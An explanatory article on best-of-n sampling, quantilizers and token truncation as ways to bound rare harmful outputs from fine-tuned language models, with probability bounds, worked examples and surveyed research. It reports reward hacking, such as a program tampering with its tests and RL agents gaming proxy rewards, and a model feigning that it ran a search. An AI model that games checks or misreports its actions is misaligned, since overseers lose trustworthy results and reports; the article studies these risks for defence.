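# Best-of-n sampling and quantile truncation as tools for tail risk in fine-tuned models

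## Base models, proxy rewards and rare failures

A large language model writes text by sampling from a probability distribution, so the same question can get a good answer on one draw and a poor one on the next. Developers can make good answers more likely in several ways without building a new model. In best-of-n sampling, they draw n outputs, score each one and return the highest scorer. In quantile truncation, they discard every output that scores below a cut-off and sample from the rest. In fine-tuning with a KL penalty, they adjust the model itself to raise the average score, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. These methods usually improve the typical output, but they also change how often the model produces rare, very bad outputs, sometimes making them more frequent. Basic probability theory is enough to calculate the size of this change.

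### A distribution over whole outputs

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, including a special symbol that ends the text. Multiplying these probabilities along the text gives the probability of the complete output, as Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation*, set out:

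π0(y) = π0(y1) × π0(y2 | y1) × … × π0(end | y1, …, yT)

Here y is the whole output, y1 to yT are its tokens, and the bar means "given". The prompt is fixed, so it is left out of the notation. The *base distribution* π0 is the distribution over outputs before selection or fine-tuning, and the *policy* π is the distribution afterwards. "Base" is a relative term, since the starting model has often already had a round of training on human-written answers.

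Next-token probabilities can leave some chance that the text never ends, in which case the probabilities of all finite outputs sum to less than one. Capping the output length removes this problem, which *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (2022) covers in detail.

Almost every individual output is extremely improbable, even if it is perfectly ordinary. If each token in a 200-token answer has probability 1/2, the whole answer has probability 2^−200, or about 6 × 10^−61. So "rare" has to describe a set of outputs of some kind rather than a single string.

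### What a reward model measures

Selection needs a score. The ideal one would be *true utility*, how good an output really is, but nobody can compute that for arbitrary text. The usual stand-in is a reward model, a second network (often a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number) that developers fit to human judgements. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard recipe. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The fit then assumes that their choice depends only on the gap between the two scores, through the Bradley–Terry formula:

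P(y beats y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(U(y) − U(y′)))

A gap of 1 means y wins about 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 means about 95%. The score U(y) is the *proxy reward*. Because only gaps enter the formula, adding 100 to every score would fit the data equally well, as Liu and colleagues point out. Scores therefore have no natural zero, and no particular score means "safe".

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the difference between the score and the real thing as an error term:

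U(y) = V(y) + X(y)

with V the true utility and X the error. As a definition of X this assumes nothing. The assumptions come in when someone says how X behaves, for instance that it is independent of V, which Kwa and colleagues themselves think is false in practice.

The reward model's error comes from having too few comparisons and from annotators who disagree or are biased. For rare failures, having too few comparisons matters most. Suppose developers collect 100,000 comparisons, or 200,000 outputs, and a kind of failure occurs once in a million draws from the base distribution. The expected number of examples in the data is 0.2, so the reward model's score for such an output is extrapolated from other outputs.

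Sometimes the error consists of harm that the score misses. A program can pass every test and also send a password to a stranger, and if the reward model scores only the test results, the leak doesn't lower the score. The *hidden cost* c(y), which is zero or positive, is the size of this harm. It lowers V by c(y) but doesn't change U, so it adds c(y) to the error X.

### Tail risk, and why small rates matter

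*Tail risk* can mean a probability or an expected harm. For the probability, fix a set B of unacceptable outputs and add up the policy's probability on it:

π(B) = sum of π(y) over all y in B

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses this form, where B is the set of outputs to a given query that a judge model labels harmful. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) defines its set as the responses whose severity grade reaches a threshold, but in its set-up the prompt is random and the response is deterministic.

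The other form is the expected hidden cost, E_π[c], the average of c(y) over the policy's outputs. Unlike π(B), it gives more weight to worse outputs. An output with a one-in-a-million chance and a cost of a million adds as much to the average as a cost of 1 incurred every time. If c is 1 on B and 0 everywhere else, the two forms are equal.

A model that fails once in a million queries will fail about 1,000 times in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) puts the daily traffic of deployed models in the billions of queries, and typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands. A test of 1,000 queries has about a 0.1% chance of catching even one such failure, which is why estimating small failure rates is a separate area of study.

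Measured rates can be much higher than one in a million. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search in 35.2 per 100,000 sampled production responses. This is mild dishonesty, but at that rate a billion responses would contain about 352,000 cases.

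One good answer does not show that a prompt is safe. Angell and colleagues gave several safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, without wording designed to get around refusals. When Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, took the most probable token at every step, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 random draws per request, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. A judge model labelled the answers, and even a very accurate judge will wrongly flag some answers over 10,000 draws. But the same judge flagged only 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B, so false positives probably do not explain most of the increase.

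### The density ratio and a one-line bound

Selection and fine-tuning both work by making some outputs more probable and others less. The *density ratio* of an output, π(y)/π0(y), is the factor by which a method multiplies its probability. Let M be the largest density ratio over all outputs. Then, summing over the outputs in B,

π(B) = Σ π0(y) × [π(y)/π0(y)] ≤ M × Σ π0(y) = M × π0(B)

Multiplying each term by c(y) and summing over all outputs gives the matching bound on hidden cost, E_π[c] ≤ M × E_π0[c]. This step requires that c is never negative.

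The bound holds even if nobody can list or recognise the bad outputs in B and the reward model is wrong about all of them. If M is 10 and the base distribution fails once in a million draws, the policy fails at most once in 100,000 draws, or 10,000 times in a billion.

The bound also requires the base distribution to be fairly safe already, because the limit it sets is M times that distribution's risk. M must be finite, which rules out any policy that produces outputs the base distribution never would. M also cannot fall below 1, because both distributions sum to one. The bound can therefore limit how much a method increases risk, but it can never show that the method reduces it.

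### An average is not a maximum

The usual measure of how far fine-tuning has moved a model is the *KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler), the average under the policy of the logarithm of the density ratio:

KL(π, π0) = Σ π(y) × ln[π(y)/π0(y)]

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The difficulty with using an average for rare failures is that it can stay small even when its largest term is enormous.

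Suppose there are only two outcomes, "fine" and "failure". The base distribution fails once in a million draws, and a policy fails once in a hundred. The density ratio on failure is 10,000, with a logarithm of 9.21, but the policy fails on only 1% of draws, so failure contributes 0.092 to the KL divergence. The fine outcome is slightly less likely under the policy and contributes −0.010. The total is 0.082 nats, so the policy appears to have barely moved from the base distribution.

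Compare a policy that samples from the base distribution restricted to some set of outputs holding a tenth of its probability. (A quantilizer does this, with the top-scoring tenth as the set.) Every surviving output becomes exactly ten times as probable, so the average log ratio and the largest one are both ln 10, or 2.303 nats. By KL divergence this policy has moved about 28 times as far as the other. By failures it is at least a thousand times safer:

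| Distribution | KL divergence (nats) | Largest density ratio | Failures in a billion draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Fails once in a hundred | 0.082 | 10,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Restricted to a tenth | 2.303 | 10 | at most 10,000 |

van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, put both quantities in one family, the Rényi divergences, which run through a parameter called the order. KL divergence has order 1 and the logarithm of the largest density ratio has order infinity. At that end of the family, as *Contraction of Rényi Divergences for Discrete Channels* (2026) puts it, a maximum replaces the expectation. Van Erven and Harremoës prove that the divergence never decreases as the order rises, so a cap on the largest ratio also caps the KL divergence. The table shows that the reverse fails.

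### Heavy and light tails

The word "tail" also describes the distribution of a number, such as the error X across random outputs. There it means the probability of exceeding x as x grows. Following the definition that Kwa and colleagues use, a distribution is *heavy-tailed* if

e^(tx) × P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0

This means that the tail shrinks more slowly than every decaying exponential. A distribution is *light-tailed* if this fails, meaning that the tail is at most a constant multiple of some fixed decaying exponential along some sequence of x tending to infinity.

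The normal distribution is light-tailed. A standard normal variable exceeds 10 with probability of about 8 × 10^−24, and if it does, the chance that it also exceeds 11 is about 1 in 40,000. The Pareto distribution with P(X > x) = 1/x² for x above 1 is heavy-tailed. A variable with this distribution exceeds 10 with probability 1%, and if it does, the chance that it also exceeds 11 is 83%. This difference matters a lot when selecting the highest scores, because a normal variable that exceeds a high threshold tends to do so only slightly, while a Pareto variable often exceeds it by a wide margin.

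A model with a length cap has finitely many outputs, so its reward errors have a maximum and cannot strictly be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues therefore call an error effectively heavy-tailed when it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range.

### Bad outputs with low scores and with high scores

Many bad outputs, such as gibberish, insults and obviously wrong answers, tend to get a low proxy reward, so any method that selects for high reward will remove most of them. But selection also makes bad outputs more common when the reward model scores them highly, so it doesn't necessarily cut off the bad tail.

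Suppose ten outputs in a million are unacceptable, and the reward model gives nine of them low scores but places one in the top tenth. Keeping only the top tenth of outputs removes the nine but makes the remaining one ten times as probable, so the failure rate is still ten in a million. The reward model does not detect the remaining failure, so raising the cut-off increases the failure rate for as long as that output scores above it.

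A similar effect occurs in training, with failures far more common than these. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments comparing reinforcement learning with plain supervised training on four sizes of Qwen3-VL-Instruct, a model that takes images as well as text. The automated rewards were imperfect in various ways. Under a range of reward designs, a more trustworthy judge rejected a larger share of outputs among the samples where reinforcement learning had gained proxy reward than among the samples as a whole. Some of the models had learned to refuse harmless requests, and some to fill in a high-scoring template whatever the input. Because these results come from training rather than selection from a fixed model, they illustrate the mechanism but don't give a rate for it.

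### Truncation by token is a different operation

In text generation, "truncation" more commonly means dropping improbable tokens at each step, an older usage unrelated to reward. Most chat systems offer a setting for this. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable next tokens. Top-p sampling, which *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p. That paper attributed incoherent text to an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of unlikely tokens. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Truncation Samplers Are Nested*, count roughly a dozen such rules in use, nearly all of which sort the tokens by probability and keep some number from the top.

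A small cut at each token can remove most of the distribution over whole outputs. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) makes explicit that an output survives only if every one of its tokens does. If the rule keeps 95% of the probability at each of 100 steps, only 0.95^100, or 0.6%, of the base distribution survives as complete outputs, and each survivor becomes about 169 times as probable. In general, the density ratio of a surviving output is the product of 1/(probability kept) over its tokens. Real rules often keep nearly all the probability at a step, so the ratio is usually smaller than in this example, but the worst case grows exponentially with length. By contrast, keeping the top tenth of whole outputs by reward gives a density ratio of at most 10, whatever their length.

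Token truncation can also change how the remaining strings rank by probability. Gareev and colleagues give an example with four symbols and k = 2, in which "ab" is more probable than "ba" under the model but less probable after truncation. Truncation rescales the first symbol's probability by the same factor in both strings, so the reversal must come from the second symbol. The rule keeps less total probability after "b" than after "a", so dividing by that total raises the probability of "ba" more.

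The effect of truncation on rare failures is hard to predict in general. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022), which proposed a truncation rule of this kind, lists among its limitations that it is very difficult to know what kinds of sequences such rules forbid. Truncation removes failures that depend on a single very unlikely token, but a harmful answer in ordinary words can pass the cutoff at every step. Renormalization never lowers the probability of a token that passes, so the whole answer ends up at least as probable as before.

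## Quantilizers: sampling only from the top fraction

A policy that always returns the output with the highest proxy reward has an enormous density ratio. If that output is a 200-token answer with a base probability of 6 × 10^−61, the policy multiplies its probability by about 1.6 × 10^60, which makes any bound containing that factor useless. A *quantilizer* keeps the ratio small by picking at random from the top-scoring fraction of outputs.

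Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers while she was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Her earliest post listed in *Quantilization*, the LessWrong forum's index of the subject, dates from September 2015. She developed the idea in *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*, a 2016 workshop paper. The abstract, reprinted in MIRI's *New paper*, gives the example of a system whose goal is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash.

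Satisficing, an older remedy, means accepting any option that is good enough. But a satisficing system could reach its threshold by building a maximiser and handing the decision over to it. A quantilizer could do this too, but only if the action has some probability under the base distribution. If that probability is one in a billion, a quantilizer that samples from the top tenth takes the action at most once in 100 million draws on average.

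### The definition and the cost bound

Choose a fraction q between 0 and 1. Rank all outputs by proxy reward and keep the highest-scoring ones until together they hold probability q under the base distribution. Then sample from these in proportion to their base probabilities:

πq(y) = π0(y)/q if y is in the top fraction, and 0 otherwise

The fraction refers to probability, so the "top tenth" may contain far fewer or far more than a tenth of the distinct outputs. If an output straddles the cut-off, it gets only the probability needed to bring the total to one, so its density ratio is below 1/q. With q = 1 the quantilizer is the base distribution, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximiser over the outputs that the base distribution can produce. In Taylor's setting the outputs are actions, and the base distribution might weight each action by how likely a human is to take it.

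Let k be the average hidden cost under the base distribution. No density ratio exceeds 1/q, so the general bound on hidden cost, with M = 1/q, gives

E_πq[c] ≤ k/q

With q = 0.1 the expected cost is at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and with q = 0.01 at most 100 times. The expected cost reaches this limit when all of the hidden cost lies in the top fraction, and is zero when all of it lies below that fraction.

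### Why no other policy gives a better trade

Taylor also proved that no other policy gets more proxy reward than a quantilizer with the same worst-case cost. Suppose developers know only that the cost c is never negative and averages at most k under the base distribution. They don't know which outputs are costly, so they judge a policy π by its worst-case expected cost.

The same general bound limits the expected cost of π to M × k, and some cost function reaches this limit. Take the output y* with the largest ratio, and suppose it carries all the cost:

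c(y*) = k/π0(y*), and c(y) = 0 for every other y

The average cost is k under the base distribution and π(y*) × k/π0(y*), or M × k, under the policy. The worst-case expected cost of any policy is therefore k times its largest density ratio, so limiting that cost to C means limiting the ratio to C/k. If k is 0.01 and the developers can accept an expected cost of 0.1, no output may be more than ten times as probable under the policy as under the base distribution. If a policy sometimes produces outputs the base distribution never would, its worst-case expected cost is unbounded, because those outputs can have any cost without affecting k.

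It remains to find the highest average proxy reward under a ratio limit, which we can write as 1/q. Let t be the proxy reward at the quantilizer's cut-off, and let π be any other policy that respects the limit. Then

E_πq[U] − E_π[U] = Σ (πq(y) − π(y)) × (U(y) − t)

Subtracting t does not change the total, because each policy's probabilities sum to one. For an output that scores above t, the quantilizer assigns the maximum allowed probability, π0(y)/q, so both factors are at least zero. For an output that scores below t, πq(y) is zero, so neither factor is positive and their product is at least zero. Outputs that score exactly t contribute nothing. The sum is therefore at least zero, so π cannot have a higher expected score than the quantilizer.

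Random choice is essential to this result. Developers might be tempted to give each output a combined score, such as U(y) + λ ln π0(y), and return the single best one, which would score well and also be fairly typical. But the policy would return it every time, so its density ratio would be 1/π0(y), which is astronomical for a long text. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that with a continuum of actions, every algorithm that picks one action by a weighted sum of this kind can do arbitrarily badly. (A KL penalty applies to a whole distribution, and its optimum stays random.)

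### A worked example

Suppose a model writes programs, and the proxy reward comes from automated tests. True utility is the proxy reward minus any hidden cost. Half of the programs score 2, 40% score 5, 9% score 8 and just under 1% score 10. One program in a million scores 20 by tampering with the tests, and it also does damage with a hidden cost of 10,000, so the average hidden cost k is 0.01.

| Policy | Average proxy reward | Average hidden cost | Average true utility | Harmful programs in a billion |
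|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution (q = 1) | 3.82 | 0.01 | 3.81 | 1,000 |
| q = 0.1 | 8.20 | 0.10 | 8.10 | 10,000 |
| q = 0.01 | 10.00 | 1.00 | 9.00 | 100,000 |
| q = 0.001 | 10.01 | 10.00 | 0.01 | 1,000,000 |
| Always the top scorer | 20 | 10,000 | −9,980 | 1,000,000,000 |

The harmful program has the highest score, so it stays in the top fraction however small q is, and the average cost grows by the full factor of 1/q. The average reward grows much more slowly. Going from the top 1% to the top 0.1% adds 0.01 to the average reward and 9 to the average cost.

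If the developers knew k, they could choose the q that maximises E_πq[U] − k/q, the true utility that the bound guarantees. Here that is q = 0.01, but the best choice depends heavily on k. If the harmful program did three times as much damage, the average true utility would be 7.00 at q = 0.01 and 7.90 at q = 0.1, so the more cautious setting would be better. The developers could not tell these cases apart using a test set of a few thousand programs, because it would almost certainly contain no harmful one.

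The choice of q should be different when the score is coarse. If programs are scored only as pass or fail and 30% pass, every q up to 0.3 gives the same average reward. Sampling from all the passing programs (q = 0.3) limits the density ratio to 3.3. Keeping only an arbitrary third of them (q = 0.1) would raise that limit to 10 without increasing the average reward.

### What the guarantee assumes

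The cost bound is useful only under four conditions:

- Hidden cost is never negative.
- The average hidden cost under the base distribution is small.
- Developers can tolerate a risk 1/q times as large.
- The system makes the choice once.

*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (Kosoy, 2018) assumes an unknown cost function that is never negative and averages at most 1 under a reference distribution. The limit on average cost fails if the reference distribution is itself unsafe. It can also fail when that distribution is modeled on a careful human, if ordinary actions have very large consequences. If the human's expected cost k is already large, then k/q, the bound on expected cost when sampling from the top fraction q, is too large to be reassuring. MIRI lists a related weakness, which is that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

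Whether a factor of 1/q is tolerable depends on the harm. A tenfold increase in rude answers may be acceptable when the base rate is one in a million, but a tenfold increase in the chance of an irreversible accident may not be. The factors can multiply over many choices, which is why quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

Instead of assuming that the average harm is small, one can assume that the score is wrong in only a few places. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies an agent that moves between states, a few of which show a false reward. The paper's quantilising agent explores until it has visited every state, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ and stays there. The threshold δ is one minus the square root of the fraction of corrupt states, so it is 0.99 when one state in 10,000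 is corrupt. As that fraction shrinks, the agent's average shortfall from the best possible reward gets close to zero.

This agent's cut-off is a fixed score, while Taylor's is a fraction, and the two can behave very differently. The density ratio above a fixed score is one divided by the probability of reaching it, so the ratio is 10 if a tenth of outputs reach the score and a million if one in a million does. The method is therefore safe only when high-scoring outputs with accurate scores greatly outnumber those with corrupt scores.

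### Hidden benefits as well as hidden costs

A reward model can also underrate an output. To cover this, Carey defines a "robust reward problem", in which true utility is the proxy reward plus an unknown implicit reward I:

V(y) = U(y) + I(y)

This I is the error X with its sign reversed. The base distribution consists of human demonstrations, and all that is known about I's average over them is that it is at least −k. The reasoning is that a teacher who leaves something out of the score should still demonstrate it properly. Carey asks which policy has the best guaranteed performance, and the answer depends on how large I can be in each direction.

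Suppose first that I never exceeds some number b. Then b − I is never negative and averages at most k + b under the base distribution, so the earlier argument applies to it and gives

E_πq[V] ≥ E_πq[U] − k/q − b × (1 − q)/q

With b = 0 this is Taylor's bound, and Carey shows that quantilizers still have the best guarantee for larger b, but the guarantee weakens quickly as b grows. With k = 0.01 and q = 0.1, the largest possible deduction is 0.1 if there are no hidden benefits and 9.1 if outputs can have a hidden benefit of 1. In the worst case, the lower 90% of outputs each have a hidden benefit of 1 and the top 10% each have a hidden loss of 9.1. The average over the base distribution is then −0.01, but the quantilizer samples only from the top 10%, so its average hidden loss is 9.1.

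If hidden value has no limit in either direction, no q below 1 gives any guarantee. Suppose an output y that the quantilizer keeps has a hidden loss of α/π0(y), and an output z that it drops has a hidden benefit of α/π0(z). The two cancel exactly under the base distribution. Under a quantilizer with q = 0.1, the benefit disappears and the loss becomes ten times as frequent, so the average hidden value is −10α, and α can be as large as we like. The same construction works against every policy other than the base distribution, because any such policy makes some output more common and another less common. Only exact imitation of the base distribution has a guarantee, which is E_π0[U] − k.

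Quantilizers are not the best choice when hidden losses are bounded. Suppose no output can have a hidden loss of more than 5, while hidden benefits are unlimited. In the programming example, plain optimisation, which always takes the top scorer, then guarantees at least 20 − 5 = 15. Imitation guarantees 3.81. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 guarantees only 8.20 − 5 = 3.20, because in the worst case all the programs it keeps have the maximum loss and all the hidden benefits are in the programs it discards. Carey proves that the best guarantee in this setting always comes from either plain optimisation or imitation.

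These negative results depend on knowing only the signed average of I, which lets large benefits offset large losses. If developers could instead limit the average size of the error, so that E_π0|U − V| is at most k, this offsetting would be impossible. Because the overestimates are never negative and would average at most k, the quantilizer's true utility would again be at least E_πq[U] − k/q. Such a limit is hard to establish, since a few enormous errors that nobody has sampled can dominate the average.

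Carey's results also concern net value, so they do not change the bound on failures. The probability of an unacceptable output is never negative, and a quantilizer multiplies it by at most 1/q, whatever hidden benefits other outputs have.

### Experiments on specification gaming

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks where a learner can score well by gaming the specification, that is, by satisfying the stated reward in a way the designer didn't want. These are early experiments with games and small models, so they aren't evidence about language models in particular.

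In the first task, Mountain Car, a car has to get out of a valley quickly, but the proxy reward is how far to the right it is at each step. In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to stay upright and move forward, and the proxy reward is how far it leans forward at the ankle. In Video Pinball, the proxy reward is the game score. Trapping the ball between two bumpers is a known way to collect points indefinitely, so the true reward subtracts a penalty for the time the ball spends there.

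Carey collected 901 human runs of Mountain Car and 3,835 of Hopper, and took 380 runs of Video Pinball from an existing dataset. To build each quantilizer, he ranked the human runs by proxy reward, kept the top fraction and trained a neural network to copy them. He compared the quantilizers with a network trained on all the runs and with a reinforcement learner trained to maximise the proxy reward.

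The reinforcement learners gamed all three tasks, getting a high proxy reward but a low true reward. The car stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish line, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilizers did better than the reinforcement learners.

The quantilizers were much less impressive when compared with plain imitation. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat imitation, but those with larger q barely improved on it. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. One of these, Video Pinball, should have been their best case, since it is the only one of the three tasks where hidden value has an upper limit and Taylor's guarantee applies.

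One likely reason is that the theory assumes exact sampling from the top fraction, while these quantilizers were networks trained on a limited number of runs. Carey names both the approximation and the limited data as sources of error. The top 1% of the Hopper data is about 38 runs, and the top 1% of the pinball data would be about four, which is very little to learn a game from. The paper also reports results for q = 0.1 and q = 0.01, although its methods give a range of 0.125 to 0.5. The experiments therefore support quantilizing rather than maximising a bad proxy, but only weakly support quantilizing rather than imitating.

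### Targeted impact

Taylor argued that what she called "targeted impact" may let a quantilizer become more useful without becoming proportionally more dangerous, even though the 1/q limit on the increase in harm seems to rule this out. As MIRI summarises the argument, designers would specify a restricted domain in which the quantilizer has low impact, without requiring low impact overall. They might then get much of the benefit of maximising without proportional harm.

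In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn (2022) could not follow this argument. Taylor's section on targeted impact ends with the same condition as her general cost bound, so it appears to produce the same algorithm, and Jermyn asked readers to explain where the improvement comes from.

In the best case, a quantilizer greatly increases the average benefit without increasing the average harm. Suppose a quantilizer with q = 0.01 designs machine components, and the score measures only how well each component works. If nearly all the useful designs are in the top 1%, the average benefit rises almost a hundredfold. If harm outside the workshop is unrelated to the score, its average stays at k, the value before selection, because selecting for a high score doesn't affect it.

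But this depends on an assumption about the task, and the proven limit is still k/q. A design might score well because it uses a dangerous material, so that harm and score rise together. Jermyn's objection is therefore fair as far as guarantees go. Restricting the domain can make k smaller or give designers a reason to expect less harm than the worst case, but it can't improve the factor of 1/q.

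### How much selection does a quantilizer provide?

Another objection is that a quantilizer is just an optimiser with a very short output. In a long, fixed list of random draws from the base distribution, the first draw from the top fraction q appears on average at about position 1/q, which takes about log2(1/q) bits to write down. An optimiser that can output only a few more bits than this can therefore pick a draw from the list that is as good as what the quantilizer would return.

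The argument also works in the other direction. An optimiser limited to m bits can choose among at most 2^m outputs. If the base distribution gives each of them a probability of at least 2^−m, up to a constant factor, then the output the optimiser chooses has at least that probability. A quantilizer with q equal to the chosen output's probability always does at least as well, because nothing in its top fraction scores lower than that output.

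On this view, q = 0.1 provides 3.3 bits of optimisation, q = 0.01 provides 6.6, and even q = 0.000001 provides only 20. The objection is that if restricting a powerful system's output is not a satisfactory way to control it, neither is quantilizing.

The calculation correctly compares how well the two systems score, but it leaves out harm that the scores don't measure. That harm depends on the outputs being selected from, so the quantilizer's safety comes from its base distribution, not from the number of bits. Twenty bits of selection among all short computer programs could produce something no human would ever write. If the programs came from a careful engineer instead, the same amount of selection could still pick a bad one, but its base probability would limit how often.

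The objection is stronger as a point about usefulness. Jermyn notes that the simple way to quantilize a generative model takes about 1/q samples, so compute grows in proportion to 1/q while optimisation grows only with the logarithm of 1/q. A larger model may be a better use of the same money. He also sees little safety advantage over the model itself, since whatever makes the quantilizer more capable also takes it further from ordinary behaviour.

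A commenter on his post replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than optimisers that don't start from a generative model, in cases where the training distribution is safe and the task doesn't need hard filtering. The commenter said they were never meant to make generative models themselves safer, and suggested training a second model on the filtered outputs to avoid the repeated sampling. The commenter seems right about the aim, but also concedes that quantilizers suit tasks the base model can already do fairly often.

 

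### Cutting off the top as well

Alex Altair asked in a 2023 LessWrong post why quantilizers don't also discard the highest scorers, which seems natural if those are the most suspicious. A policy could, for example, sample between the 85th and 95th percentiles of proxy reward instead of above the 90th.

If a band holds a fraction w of the base distribution, every output in it has a density ratio of 1/w. The band from the 85th to the 95th percentile has w = 0.1, so its ratio is 10, the same as for the top tenth. The worst-case cost is therefore the same, but the band's average proxy reward is usually lower and never higher. Keeping the lower cut-off at the 90th percentile and discarding the top 5% raises the worst-case cost, because the band is half as wide and the ratio rises to 20.

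Whether the cut helps in practice depends on where the bad outputs are. Suppose the base distribution produces ten failures in a million draws:

| Where the failures lie | Top tenth (failures per million) | 85th to 95th percentile (failures per million) |
|---|---|---|
| All above the 95th percentile | 100 | 0 |
| All between the 90th and 95th | 100 | 100 |
| All between the 85th and 90th | 0 | 100 |
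| Evenly spread above the 85th | 67 | 67 |

The band does better only when failures are more common above the 95th percentile than between the 85th and the 90th. This is plausible if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, since the highest scores may then be mostly error. Developers who knew the exact distributions of error and true utility could calculate the best percentile and always take an output from there instead of choosing at random. But small mistakes about those distributions can change the calculated percentile a lot, and Taylor's worst-case argument is meant for developers who don't know them.

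In the programming example, discarding the top one in 100,000 programs would remove the harmful program and leave the average reward of the top tenth at 8.20. If that program had scored 9 instead of 20, it would have stayed in the top tenth, and the cut would have removed only good programs.

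## Best-of-n sampling compared with truncation

To sample from exactly the top tenth of outputs, developers need to know the cut-off score, which differs for every prompt. Best-of-n sampling needs no cut-off, because the system draws n outputs independently for one prompt and returns the one with the highest score. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) count it among the most widely used ways of improving a finished model's answers, and measure the computation it requires by the number of outputs the system draws and scores.

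### How best-of-n changes each output's probability

Let u be an output's *reward quantile*, meaning the probability that a fresh draw from the base distribution scores no higher than it does. Suppose for now that no two outputs have the same score and that every single output is very improbable. For an output to be the winner, it has to be one of the n draws, and the other n − 1 draws all have to score lower. The first condition contributes a factor of n and the second a factor of u^(n−1), so the density ratio is

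π(y)/π0(y) = n × u^(n−1)

Best-of-10 sampling multiplies an output's probability by 10 at the very top of the ranking, 3.9 at the 90th percentile, 1 at about the 77th and 0.02 at the median. It therefore makes outputs above about the 77th percentile more common and all others rarer. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 multiplies the probability by 10 above the 90th percentile and by zero below it.

The formula depends only on a score's rank, not its size. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, point out that multiplying every reward by a positive constant leaves the choice unchanged, as does any other change that preserves the order. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024), which trains a model to imitate best-of-n, suggests that using ranks may make its training objective less sensitive to outliers. If the reward model mistakenly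 gives one output a score of a million when the next best has 5, that output is exactly as likely to be chosen as it would be with a score of 5.01.

### The factor-n bound

Since u is at most 1, the density ratio is at most n. Setting M = n in the general bounds shows that best-of-n multiplies the probability of failure and the expected hidden cost by at most n.

There is a more direct argument for the failure probability. The system can return an unacceptable output only if at least one of its n draws is unacceptable, which happens with probability

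1 − (1 − π0(B))^n ≤ n × π0(B)

This argument does not depend on the score, so it also holds for tied scores and for any other rule for choosing among the n draws, including one chosen maliciously. Best-of-n reaches the left-hand side exactly when every unacceptable output outranks every acceptable one.

The limit is only useful while n is small compared with 1/π0(B). Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, give an example where 1% of draws are unsafe outputs that score higher than every safe one. The system then returns an unsafe output at least 63% of the time with n = 100, and 99% of the time with n = 500. Angell and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B imply that best-of-10,000 would have returned a harmful answer to about 74% of their requests if the reward model had scored harmful answers highest.

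### The KL divergence, and when the usual formula is too high

The KL divergence is the average of ln(n × u^(n−1)) over the outputs that best-of-n returns, or ln n + (n − 1) × E[ln u]. The winner's quantile is at most u with probability u^n, since all n draws have to fall there. It follows that −ln u exceeds t with probability e^(−nt), which is an exponential distribution with mean 1/n. Therefore

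KL(π, π0) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

This gives 0.19 nats for n = 2, 1.40 for n = 10 and 3.62 for n = 100. For large n, the value is about one nat below ln n, the logarithm of the largest ratio.

Researchers treated this formula as exact for years. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proved that in general it is only an upper bound. The paper's simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one scoring 0 and the other 1. Best-of-n returns the worse output with probability 2^−n, so the KL divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps growing with n.

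The proof arranges the outputs by score on the line from 0 to 1, giving each an interval as long as its base probability. Drawing an output is then the same as picking a uniformly random point on the line, and best-of-n picks the highest of n such points. The formula gives the KL divergence of that highest point's distribution from the uniform distribution. The system returns only the output whose interval contains the point, so the position within the interval is lost. Losing information can't increase a KL divergence, so the formula is an upper bound on the divergence between the best-of-n and base output distributions.

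Beirami and colleagues show that if no output has a base probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, which is negligible for long answers with many possible wordings. The error becomes large once n is well above one divided by the base probability of the top-scoring output, because further draws then mostly repeat that output. Beirami and colleagues tested this on Gemma 9B, an open model from Google, with prompts that included "What is the capital of France?" For prompts like this, whose answers vary little, the formula was already loose at n of about 20.

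This mistake matters little for tail risk. It overstates how far best-of-n is from the base model, and it doesn't affect the factor-n bound.

### The same average reward with a different worst case

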